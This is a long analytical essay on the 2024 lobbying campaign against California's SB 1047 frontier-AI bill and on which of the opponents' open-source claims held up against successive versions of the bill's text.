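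At the end of the interview, Midha told listeners to read the bill, phone their Assembly member before the August vote, and post their objections on Twitter, where he said many legislators paid attention. The firm also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. On the site, the firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

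Some of a16z's work against the bill was less public. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's polemic against the campaign, reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers, whom Lovely does not name, as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. The firm did not respond to a request for comment. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, an October 2024 article on the blog meetrajeshwar, says that opponents more generally hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor.

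On 1 July, Wiener wrote to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator to dispute several of their public statements. a16z (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would burden startups, expose developers to new civil and criminal liability, and favour closed models over open ones. It also warned of litigation, arguing that the bill unconstitutionally interfered with interstate commerce.

In its letter, a16z described itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers, with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies. Several had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, so some might eventually have become covered developers. Many others could save money by building on models that other developers had released.

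But a16z's investments also included closed-model developers. Transformer noted that it owned a stake in OpenAI, and the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government, lists Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, among a16z's investments. The firm therefore had reason to resist duties on any of the developers it had backed. After the veto, Martin Casado, an a16z partner and forceful opponent of the bill, said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?", as Fortune (2024) reported in December.

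### Y Combinator and the founders

Y Combinator, which invests in and advises early-stage startups, circulated a letter against the bill in June, and its chief executive, Garry Tan, opposed the bill publicly. More than 130 startup founders signed the letter, claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" and that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false".

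A letter from founders had an advantage over one from investors because the complaint came from people with small companies. But Y Combinator had its own interests, including a stake in OpenAI. Ron Conway, another well-known investor, also fought the bill, though he had supported both Newsom and Wiener politically.

As well as attacking the bill, Y Combinator invited Wiener to speak in July, where he said he would consider abolishing the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that many companies disliked. He also thanked members of the open-source and AI communities for criticisms that had led to amendments. The Division was dropped from the bill the following month, but Anthropic had asked for the same change, so it can't be credited to Y Combinator alone.

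### Meta

Meta joined in publicly in June, when Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. The letter also went to Newsom's staff and key lawmakers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman complained that the bill required developers to meet standards that did not exist and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also argued that holding developers liable for events they could not prevent would discourage them from releasing models openly. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a political newsletter, described the letter as Meta's first public intervention on AI regulation in any state.

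Meta's open models were central to its AI business. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times by August 2024. In a July statement quoted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave his reasons for giving them away. He said Meta had benefited from outsiders' improvements to tools it had released earlier, such as PyTorch, which programmers use to build AI models. He also argued that open release would spread the technology's benefits and prevent a few companies from concentrating power.

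The Llama models that Meta released that week were too small for SB 1047 to cover. Training the largest took more than 3×10^25 operations, according to the a16z letter, so a successor using about three times as much computing power could have crossed the bill's first threshold. Meta was therefore defending its plans for future models, and it had more to lose from the derivative provisions than companies with closed models.

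Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, sits on Meta's board, and Yann LeCun, one of the bill's best-known academic critics, was the company's chief AI scientist. These links make it harder to count Meta, a16z and LeCun as independent opponents of the bill, although each had separate reasons to oppose it.

People with no stake in Llama also supported Zuckerberg's case for openness. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer protection agency), told a Y Combinator event in July that open-weight models help small companies bring ideas to market. She was arguing for open models in general, and people could agree with her without opposing SB 1047.

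### The academics

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, wrote the campaign's most influential article. In Fortune in early August, she claimed that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Lovely pointed out that the article did not disclose a16z's investment in her new $1 billion company. Readers should have known about the investment, but it does not show that the firm shaped her opinion. She had spent much of her career in university research, where open models are useful for reasons unrelated to venture capital.

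Ion Stoica, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. He had helped create Chatbot Arena, which ranked models by users' preferences, and three of its top six open models already came from China. Stoica also had a business interest in AI as a co-founder of Databricks, which was built on the open-source data tool Apache Spark.

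LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Andrew Ng, an entrepreneur and AI researcher who has taught large online audiences, wanted lawmakers to target particular abuses, such as deepfake pornography, require watermarks on generated material and invest more in security testing. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, also opposed the bill, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech sent open letters against it.

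Most academics feared that the bill would limit their access to large models. Few universities can afford to train one, so researchers who want to examine or alter a large model usually depend on a company to publish its parameters. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, argued that the bill would harm safety research for this reason. Universities would rarely have been covered developers themselves, but they could still have suffered if a company such as Meta had stopped publishing its best models.

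### Letters to Sacramento

Trade associations and think tanks put the same concerns in more formal letters. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, organised the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, whose signatories asked Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. They conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but they expected it to phase out open models near the frontier. They were criticising the June version, which still contained the "limited duty exemption".

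By August, letters were arriving every few days.

| Date (2024) | From | To | Main objection concerning open models, or other complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Wiener | The bill favours closed models and burdens startups |
| 7 August | Representative Zoe Lofgren | Wiener | Large companies will share fewer models |
| 8 August | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Wiener | The wording could harm the open-source community |
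| 15 August | Eight House Democrats from California | Newsom | Developers cannot control what users do |
| 19 August | House Science Committee Democrats | Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas | The amendments leave substantial problems |
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Newsom | Open-model developers may find compliance impossible |
| 28 August | Chamber of Progress and allied groups | Newsom | The bill is heavy-handed |
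| By 16 September | More than 200 researchers, founders, investors and others | Newsom | The bill will stifle open-source development |

Opponents first tried to persuade Wiener. From 15 August, two weeks before the legislature finished with the bill, most of them wrote to the governor instead, evidently expecting it to pass.

The mildest letter came from three organisations that build or distribute open models: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish models; and the research group EleutherAI. They told Wiener that they supported his goals and appreciated his team's willingness to listen, but that the bill had "significant room to be improved" (Mozilla, 2024). Mozilla later sided with the opponents. After the veto, its president, Mark Surman, complained to Roll Call that the bill made creators responsible for "the whole chain of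 innovation", but added that Mozilla favoured regulating AI and thought California could lead the way (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), stressing that small firms use open models to compete with larger ones. On the day of the Assembly vote, Newsom received another letter from a coalition that included the Bay Area Council, NetChoice, TechFreedom and R Street, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

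Large technology companies could work through trade associations without signing every letter themselves. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to trade associations that did. It cautioned that members do not always agree with their associations, as Anthropic's later support for the amended bill shows.

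### The veto petition

The *Open Letter* to Newsom, which anyone could sign online, is the best evidence of who the campaign mobilised. Its first three signatories were Berkeley computer scientists, starting with Stoica and Gonzalez. Later signatories included startup founders, students, engineers, policy advocates and a retiree. LeCun and Stoica gave their academic posts, at New York University and Berkeley, but not their ties to Meta and Databricks respectively.

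The list reached 228 entries by mid-September, but at least four people appear on it twice. It includes two a16z partners, the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm, and seven employees of Black Forest Labs, which develops image-generation models. A director of the Chamber of Progress and the founder of Context Fund also signed, although both organisations had already joined the trade coalition's letter. Adding up the signatures on all these letters would therefore overstate the number of separate opponents.

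Still, investors and lobbyists made up only a small part of the list, and many signatories explained their fears in their own words. A researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that open-source developers depended on models large companies had already trained, and that those companies would find it too risky to publish more. The founder of a healthcare company said the company could not do its work without open models. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the open-model developer Nous Research, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill.

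Others were less certain. An employee of Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, said he was "not dogmatic" but considered the bill premature because nobody yet knew the right safety standards. Some comments had little to do with open source and simply called for less regulation. Even if professional campaigners helped to organise it, the petition is evidence that a real community was worried about losing access to models.

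### Members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Wiener in a letter on 7 August, which the committee's Democrats published, that she rarely gave the state legislature her views on bills. She wrote that she had not expected SB 1047 to move so quickly and now felt obliged to comment. Within two days, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) had also come out against the bill and praised her for opposing it.

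On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. Government Technology called this an "admittedly unusual move", since members of Congress seldom intervene in a state bill, let alone before the legislature has passed it. The other signatories were Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who, like Lofgren, represented parts of Silicon Valley, and Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

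Open source was one part of the members' broader case against the bill. They wrote that open-source developers could not reasonably control what users did, and that trying to do so might violate users' privacy. They also argued that methods for testing AI were immature and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting misinformation and deepfakes.

Wiener announced his largest set of amendments on the same day as the letter, which left it partly out of date. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi still announced her opposition on 16 August, citing both Li and her congressional colleagues. Three days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in a letter to Speaker Rivas that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw problems with the bill's underlying approach.

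Lovely argued that a16z's misleading claims spread from the firm to respected people, whom others then cited as authorities. Opponents did rely on one another's authority. Pelosi relied partly on Li and the House members, OpenAI cited Pelosi and the House members, and the U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Khanna. The evidence that the objections began with a16z is weaker. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained about the bill's effect on open source in April, two months before the Midha interview, and people who had released open software for decades had their own reasons to oppose liability for other people's changes.

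### Opponents with other reasons

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August, mainly arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. It was not defending a business built on open-weight models. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision of the bill. If so, OpenAI's letter is not evidence about the shutdown or derivative-model rules, though it did add a well-known name to the opposition.

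Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least attractive places to develop AI. An Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis recorded Google as opposed unless amended, while IBM opposed the bill outright and Meta had "concerns". The L.A. Area Chamber of Commerce mostly objected to the lack of finished technical standards. Of these opponents, only Meta had made open release central to both its AI strategy and its complaint about the bill.

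### Lobbying money and polls

Spending on the campaign is hard to measure. LAist, citing state records, reported that Google spent $10.7 million to influence California's government from July to September 2024, up from an average of about $261,000 in each of the two previous quarters. But Google was fighting another bill at the time that might have forced it to pay news publishers, so it is unclear how much of the increase was related to SB 1047.

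State filings have the same weakness for other companies. In a report for the last quarter of 2024, reproduced by California Target Book, Amazon listed SB 1047 alongside several other bills and "alcohol policy". An entry like this proves that a company lobbied on the bill but does not show how much of its spending went to it. OpenAI's hiring of its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, reported in KQED's *How California lawmakers AI bills could set a new code of conduct*, is easier to interpret, though the company lobbied on other AI bills as well.

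In 2024 a16z's visible methods were mostly cheap: a podcast, a website, a form letter and the attention its partners could attract online. The spending that is easiest to attribute came later. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the firm's two founders put $25 million into a pro-AI political fund.

Both sides also commissioned polls with wording that favoured them. The California Chamber of Commerce found 46 percent of respondents opposed and 28 percent in favour after telling them that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. A poll for the Center for AI Safety found 77 percent in favour after describing "reasonable safeguards" against biological weapons and attacks on the power grid. Neither question mentioned downloadable models, so the results don't show what Californians thought about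 the open-source dispute.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, called a16z's campaign the most public and confrontational but expressed doubt that the firm had the most political influence. That doubt seems plausible, because a16z's partners were easy to notice when they published so much, whereas a private conversation between a trade association and a governor's adviser leaves little trace.

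### The supporters

Prominent AI researchers were on both sides of the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, endorsed the bill in early August, at about the time Li came out against it. Hinton had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

Some supporters of the bill had strong open-source credentials. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, which provides free public licences for creative work, argued that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular with developers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the open-source cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also supported the bill.

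Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in late August, although his company xAI might well have had to comply with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and accused it of racing recklessly towards more powerful AI, particularly liked the bill's whistleblower protections. He told CalMatters that companies under pressure could not be trusted to follow their own procedures. Meta, Google and Microsoft had hardly mentioned those protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

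Support for the bill extended well beyond the technology industry. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in support, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also asked him to sign the bill. Some were openly disagreeing with their employers, which makes their letter more credible than a company's own statement.

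### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic had the most direct effect on the text of any company. In July it refused to support the bill as it stood and proposed amendments, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division. It said it would back the bill if Wiener adopted enough of them. Other companies had also asked for changes, but Anthropic made it clearer to him what he could gain by agreeing.

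Wiener included many of the suggestions in the August amendments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. The letter gave the bill qualified support from a company that would have had to comply with it.

Amodei's letter helped supporters answer the claim that no serious developer could accept SB 1047. It was weaker evidence about developers who released their models openly, because Anthropic kept the parameters of its Claude models private and so would rarely have been responsible for what strangers did to a downloaded copy.

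## Which of the campaign's claims about open source were right?

The bill's text changed between the campaign's best-known claims. When Anjney Midha's interview appeared on 19 June, the published text was still that of 5 June, although the Assembly committee had approved its rewrite the day before. Y Combinator's letter also dates from June. Wiener answered both on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August with *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which concerned the text of 3 July. All of these predate the August amendments, so each claim should be judged against the text available when it was made.

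### A kill switch in every released model

Y Combinator wrote that the "kill switch" and safety evaluations could amount to a ban on open-source AI development. Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled. He said he had always intended this and that recent amendments made it "crystal clear".

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer" for derivatives but not for covered models themselves. This was a real drafting fault, but it only left some doubt about whether the duty covered downloaded copies. It did not amount to a requirement that every copy have a shutdown switch.

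The firm also argued that developers would have to build a switch into all their models, because they could not know before training which ones the bill would cover. By then, coverage depended on the amount and cost of the computing power used in training, and a company usually plans before spending $100 million on computing. The letter's comparison with encryption backdoors, which hackers can exploit, would fit a remote switch hidden in a published file but not a company's ability to stop programs on its own servers.

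The claim was arguable under the April text, because the shutdown duty might have covered copies held by anyone. By early August, when Fei-Fei Li wrote that the kill switch would devastate the open-source community, the claim misdescribed what the bill required. The August amendments removed the remaining ambiguity.

The bill's supporters were also too confident. Senator Wiener had written that "we believe" the bill never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. Lovely's openly partisan article quoted the sentence without "we believe", and so presented Wiener's interpretation of an unclear clause as fact.

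### Prison for developers

Y Combinator's letter said that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. This referred to a real clause in the 5 June text, which required developers to certify certain statements under penalty of perjury, including the basis for claiming an exemption and their yearly compliance with the bill.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption but kept the perjury clause. Its version required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the annual certification, which had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The developer also had to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model.

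Y Combinator's claim was false under every version of the bill. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so, as Wiener noted, it did not cover honest mistakes, wrong predictions about a model's performance, or harms the model later caused.

Andreessen Horowitz had been more careful at first. The introduction to Midha's interview warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could lead to jail for perjury, which was close to accurate. Lovely complained that the firm had mentioned criminal liability without saying that it applied only to people who lied, an unfair description of the introduction. Midha then obscured that limit by saying that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time" to advance the field.

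Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument in August. It accepted that perjury generally required purposeful conduct, but said officers would be swearing to inherently imprecise statements. They would have to choose which risks to mention and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote disaster. Lawyers would then advise them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less useful to the state. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much.

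The prediction about lawyers is believable. The fear of prosecution is less so, because by the firm's own account, perjury under California law required knowledge of the facts. An officer who read an alarming test result and left it out would have had reason to worry, but an officer who honestly judged a danger too remote to mention would not.

The narrow claim that the state could prosecute a developer for lying to it was accurate until the August amendments removed the perjury clause.

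### Responsibility for any misuse of a modified copy

Midha said that developers would be responsible for "any misuse" of their models, even after someone else had fine-tuned them. He compared this to holding a car maker liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. He also said developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for the listed harms.

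The 5 June text did neither of these things. It dealt with catastrophes, so a developer would not have been liable under the bill if a stranger used a modified copy for fraud or harassment. It required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" and, as Lovely pointed out, stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Even after a catastrophe, the state would have had to show that the developer had neglected a duty.

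Midha's claim had some basis in the bill. Every version gave the original developer duties concerning copies that strangers had modified, and most makers of tools face no comparable statute. Midha would have been right under every version if he had said that developers would have to take precautions against catastrophic misuse of modified copies.

Wiener's reply understated developers' liability under the bill. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer had failed to evaluate a model or reduce its risks and a catastrophe then followed, but the bill's text that day also let the state act on an imminent threat to public safety, before any harm occurred. He also called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than liability under existing law. It was narrower, since only the Attorney General could sue, but the bill added to developers' duties under other laws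 and replaced none of them, so it could not have reduced their total exposure.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill created new liability, although one of its reasons was weak. The firm noted that a contract usually governs the use of software and that California courts often defer to that contract by barring negligence claims for purely financial losses. That rule helps a developer sued by its own customer, but most victims of a biological weapon or a failed power grid would have no contract with the developer, and many would have suffered physical harm.

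### Startups and academics

The claim that the bill covered startups and academics was strongest before 5 June, because until then the bill also covered cheaper models if they performed well enough.

The 5 June text dropped the performance test, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was outside the bill however capable it was. On 19 June, Midha was still arguing that developers would soon match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model with far less computation, and that the threshold would therefore "quickly expand" to cover small companies. Under the new text, better efficiency would have taken models out of coverage.

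He did consider the new $100 million threshold but said nobody knew whether it included researchers' salaries, the purchase of data, or payments to people who rated the model's answers. Under the bill's text, it already included only the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices. His question about abandoned training runs was fairer, because the bill had no rule on whether they counted toward the total.

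The interviewer also confused the amount of computation with its speed, describing the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second" and saying that a 1990s Apple Macintosh would have counted as a national security threat by the bill's standards. The August letter repeated the comparison with an iPhone 14, which performs 15.8 trillion operations a second and would have broken 1990s export controls on supercomputers. At that speed, an iPhone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

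Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case about fine-tuning. Wiener had said that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, though he mentioned very large fine-tunes elsewhere in the same letter. The July text covered fine-tunes that used 3×10^25 operations or more, with no minimum cost. At the mid-2024 price of about $100 million per 10^26 operations, a fine-tune at that threshold would have cost about $30 million, but the price was falling. The $10 million minimum added in August dealt with this objection.

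The firm then overstated the point. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because derivatives had no minimum size. But a person who made a small change was not a "developer" under the bill and had none of a developer's duties. The firm also wrote in the letter that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. Their developers had trained all three from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, which none was known to have reached.

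Some startups raise very large sums, including several the firm had funded. A company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model, but a few startups would eventually have spent enough on a single model to be covered by the bill, so Wiener's statement that it did not apply to startups was too simple. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Reflection AI, a startup preparing its first open model, had raised more than $2 billion.

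Arcee AI is probably more typical. This American startup trained Trinity-Large, a large open-weight model, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 33 days. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, this cost about $20 million, roughly half of everything the company had raised. Even that was only about a fifth of what a developer had to spend on a model for the bill to cover it.

For most startups and nearly all academics, the claim was arguable until 5 June and false afterwards. They might still have lost access to models that other companies decided not to publish. Andreessen Horowitz also warned that a startup could suddenly lose a model it relied on if a court ordered the developer to shut it down. That was a risk for startups using a closed model on its developer's servers, but a startup that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept running its copy.

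### Regulatory capture by large firms

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that those rules benefit them. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" because large companies had the lawyers and lobbyists to influence its definitions, while startups and open-source researchers did not.

The behaviour of the large companies does not fit this account. Meta, Google and OpenAI fought or criticised the bill, which placed duties on companies of their size. Anthropic's behaviour comes closest to fitting it, since the company would have had to comply with the bill and obtained many of the changes it wanted. But most of those changes relaxed the rules for every covered developer, and they came two months after Midha's interview.

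The capture claim was false as an account of who wanted the bill and why. Several provisions would have made little sense in a bill meant to favor dominant firms. The June text from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices and forbade anticompetitive conduct in setting them. It gave the AI industry and the open-source community one seat each on a five-member board. It also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given startups and researchers an alternative to renting machines from large companies.

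Whether the bill would have favoured closed models is a separate question. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill contained no specific protection for open-source models, only an advisory committee and possible tax credits that would need separate legislation. The firm feared the committee's guidelines would become extra rules for open models, because courts often treat official guidance as a sign of what is reasonable.

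The fear about guidelines seems exaggerated. The June text directed that committee to write guidelines for models unable to cause critical harm, and a developer could have cited them in its defence. The firm also overlooked the most useful concession, that the shutdown duty excluded derivatives outside the developer's control.

Identical duties are a heavier burden on a developer that cannot correct its model after release, so the campaign could reasonably argue that every version of SB 1047 favoured closed models.

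### The end of open release near the frontier

The coalition organised by the R Street Institute predicted in June that the bill would gradually end the open release of models near the frontier. Midha went further, saying that legal risk would leave American open-source AI research "completely crushed". Wiener replied that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open models, and the Assembly committee noted that the bill did not ban models above any particular size.

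The coalition's prediction is the hardest of the campaign's claims to judge, because it depends on whether the risk of a lawsuit would have stopped companies from publishing models that the bill didn't forbid.

The argument starts from the premise that when a company publishes a model's parameters, most of the benefit goes to the researchers and businesses that use them for free. The company may gain some goodwill and a few outside improvements, but under SB 1047 it would have borne the legal risk for copies it could neither monitor nor recall, and that risk would have lasted as long as anyone kept a copy.

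The company also could not have known in advance how much care would be enough. No accepted test shows that a model's safeguards will survive modification, so the company might not have had a clear answer until a judge ruled after a disaster. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that courts would eventually define the bill's terms through litigation, but warned that the uncertainty would discourage developers in the meantime.

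A cautious company could easily have avoided the legal risk by keeping its best models on its own servers and publishing smaller ones. Models that would have been safe to release could therefore have stayed private even if the Attorney General never sued an open-weight developer, and supporters could have cited the lack of cases as proof that the bill was harmless.

Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a company expects to gain $20 million from publishing a model that would be worth $200 million to everyone else. It believes there is a 4 percent chance that someone will misuse a copy and a court will wrongly make the company pay for $600 million of damage. The expected loss of $24 million exceeds the expected gain, so the company keeps the model private and everyone else loses the $200 million. If the chance were 1 percent, the expected loss would be $6 million and the company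 would publish.

The answer therefore depends on how likely companies would have considered a mistaken verdict. A 4 percent chance seems very high for a developer that has tested its model thoroughly, since the estimate has to include the chance that an attack happens at all. But boards and insurers do not always decide by expected value, especially when a single loss could ruin the company.

Supporters had two good replies. The bill was meant to discourage dangerous releases, so only the loss of safe ones counts against it. And companies already faced some risk of being sued, as Wiener stressed, and had kept publishing models. The August change to "reasonable care" also gave courts a more familiar standard. Even so, a developer could not have known before releasing a model that it had done enough.

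An earlier version of the bill had come closer to doing so. The 5 June text allowed an exemption for models without dangerous capabilities, but a developer lost its protection if it ignored a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. The text defined this as a risk that another developer of a comparable model, or one of certain standards and testing bodies, had already identified by the time of release, so a developer could at least have checked what others had found. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted this definition along with the exemption, which opponents had attacked as unworkable.

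No one knows how strong the deterrent would have been. Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta and Apple, which had recently announced that they would keep some AI products out of the European Union because of its regulations. This shows that large companies do withhold products when they dislike or distrust a set of rules. It is weaker evidence about SB 1047, because the European rules covered different matters and the companies could still sell the same products everywhere else, whereas a company can't publish a model's parameters everywhere except California.

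Leaving California might not have helped developers either. Wiener said that the bill applied to every developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. The firm disagreed, because the text did not mention doing business in California and courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. Foreign developers would have had the most to gain from that uncertainty, particularly those with no offices or assets in California.

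### Judging a model by what it adds

Many defenders of open models also thought the bill measured danger against the wrong baseline. They wanted to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. If an equally capable model is already available for download, keeping a new one private doesn't make people safer, and it denies them the new model's benefits.

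The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took this approach in a July 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them then, but too little to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for rising risks and prepare to act.

SB 1047's exclusion for public information was also a marginal test, but the final text set a stricter baseline by not counting information available from other covered models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had raised the problem in June, noting that information might be online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

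Under the marginal-risk argument, once one company has published a dangerous model, a second can publish an equally dangerous one because doing so adds almost no risk. The first model's release would not have triggered the bill's exclusion.

The stricter rule guards against gradual increases in risk, which OpenAI's researchers later warned about. If each new open model is 5 percent more useful to an attacker than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the increase is 63 percent. The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive when the baseline stays fixed, which rarely happens in AI.

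An open release's added risk also depends on how the baseline treats closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In ability alone, an open release therefore adds little to what closed models already offer. But an attacker who downloads an open model also avoids the closed developer's monitoring, which is an advantage even if the open model is slightly worse.

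Evidence from 2026 supports this concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model whose developer had delayed its release, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders then have days to respond. Earlier tests in which open models added little to what attackers could do should not reassure anyone about this generation of models.

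The dispute continues. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, as Mint reported, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that such models could be used in cyber and biological attacks.

### Would the bill have covered any released model?

Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could observe how developers would have responded to it. Up to late 2026, probably no open-weight model would have come under it.

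Few developers publish the total computing power they used for training, but multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens, and then by six, gives a rough estimate of the number of operations. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token, which in many recent models are only a small share of the total. The table shows how much training text each model would have needed to reach the bill's first threshold.

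| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^26 operations | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 41 trillion | Over 3×10^25 operations, according to Andreessen Horowitz |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 520 trillion | Trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3×10^24 operations |
| Trinity-Large | 13 billion | 1,300 trillion | Cost about $20 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 340 trillion | |
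| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 160 trillion | |

The figures for Kimi K2, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). Those for its successor and for DeepSeek's model come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling).

Kimi K3 is the most doubtful case. Moonshot AI published the model's parameters on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). To reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, the company would have needed about ten times as much text as it used for K2. If it used three times as much, the main training run took about 3×10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold.

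The estimate could be substantially wrong. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Some developers now spend heavily on this stage. The estimate also leaves out any computing power used to generate training text with other models, and the bill did not specify whether that would count.

Cost is harder still to estimate. Epoch AI had to make several assumptions to convert operations into dollars when it calculated what two Chinese companies had spent on training. The bill would have used average cloud prices, which may differ greatly from what a company with its own chips pays. Still, K3 would have had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, and with prices falling, even 10^26 operations might not have cost $100 million.

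Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI introduced in February 2025, is the only candidate found so far that is clearly large enough. Epoch AI estimated that year that training it took about 4.6×10^26 operations. This is plausible given the size of the cluster, since xAI used approximately 200,000 chips, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). If each chip sustained 4×10^14 operations a second, they would have passed 10^26 in about two weeks. At $2 per chip per hour, that would have cost around $139 million.

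But xAI does not appear to have published Grok 3. When it released the older Grok 2.5 in August 2025, it promised to release Grok 3 within about six months (Jiang, *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). Musk repeated the promise in February 2026. The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) runs to August 2026 and does not include Grok 3. That is weak evidence by itself, since the timeline also leaves out Grok 2.5.

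If these estimates are right, no one would have had a developer's duties under SB 1047 for the open-weight models that people actually downloaded, except in the unlikely event of a very large fine-tune. Those models were near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models held the top four places on one widely used index on 1 September and open models held the next four. The coalition's prediction depended on open models near the frontier also being large enough for the bill to cover, and for the first two years they were not. The prediction therefore looks wrong for this period, though it could still have come true once open models grew past the threshold.

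The same facts are also a problem for the bill's supporters. They chose thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million to identify the models most likely to be dangerous, but by 2026 developers could get close to the frontier for much less, and the state agency could not have lowered the dollar threshold to cover their models.

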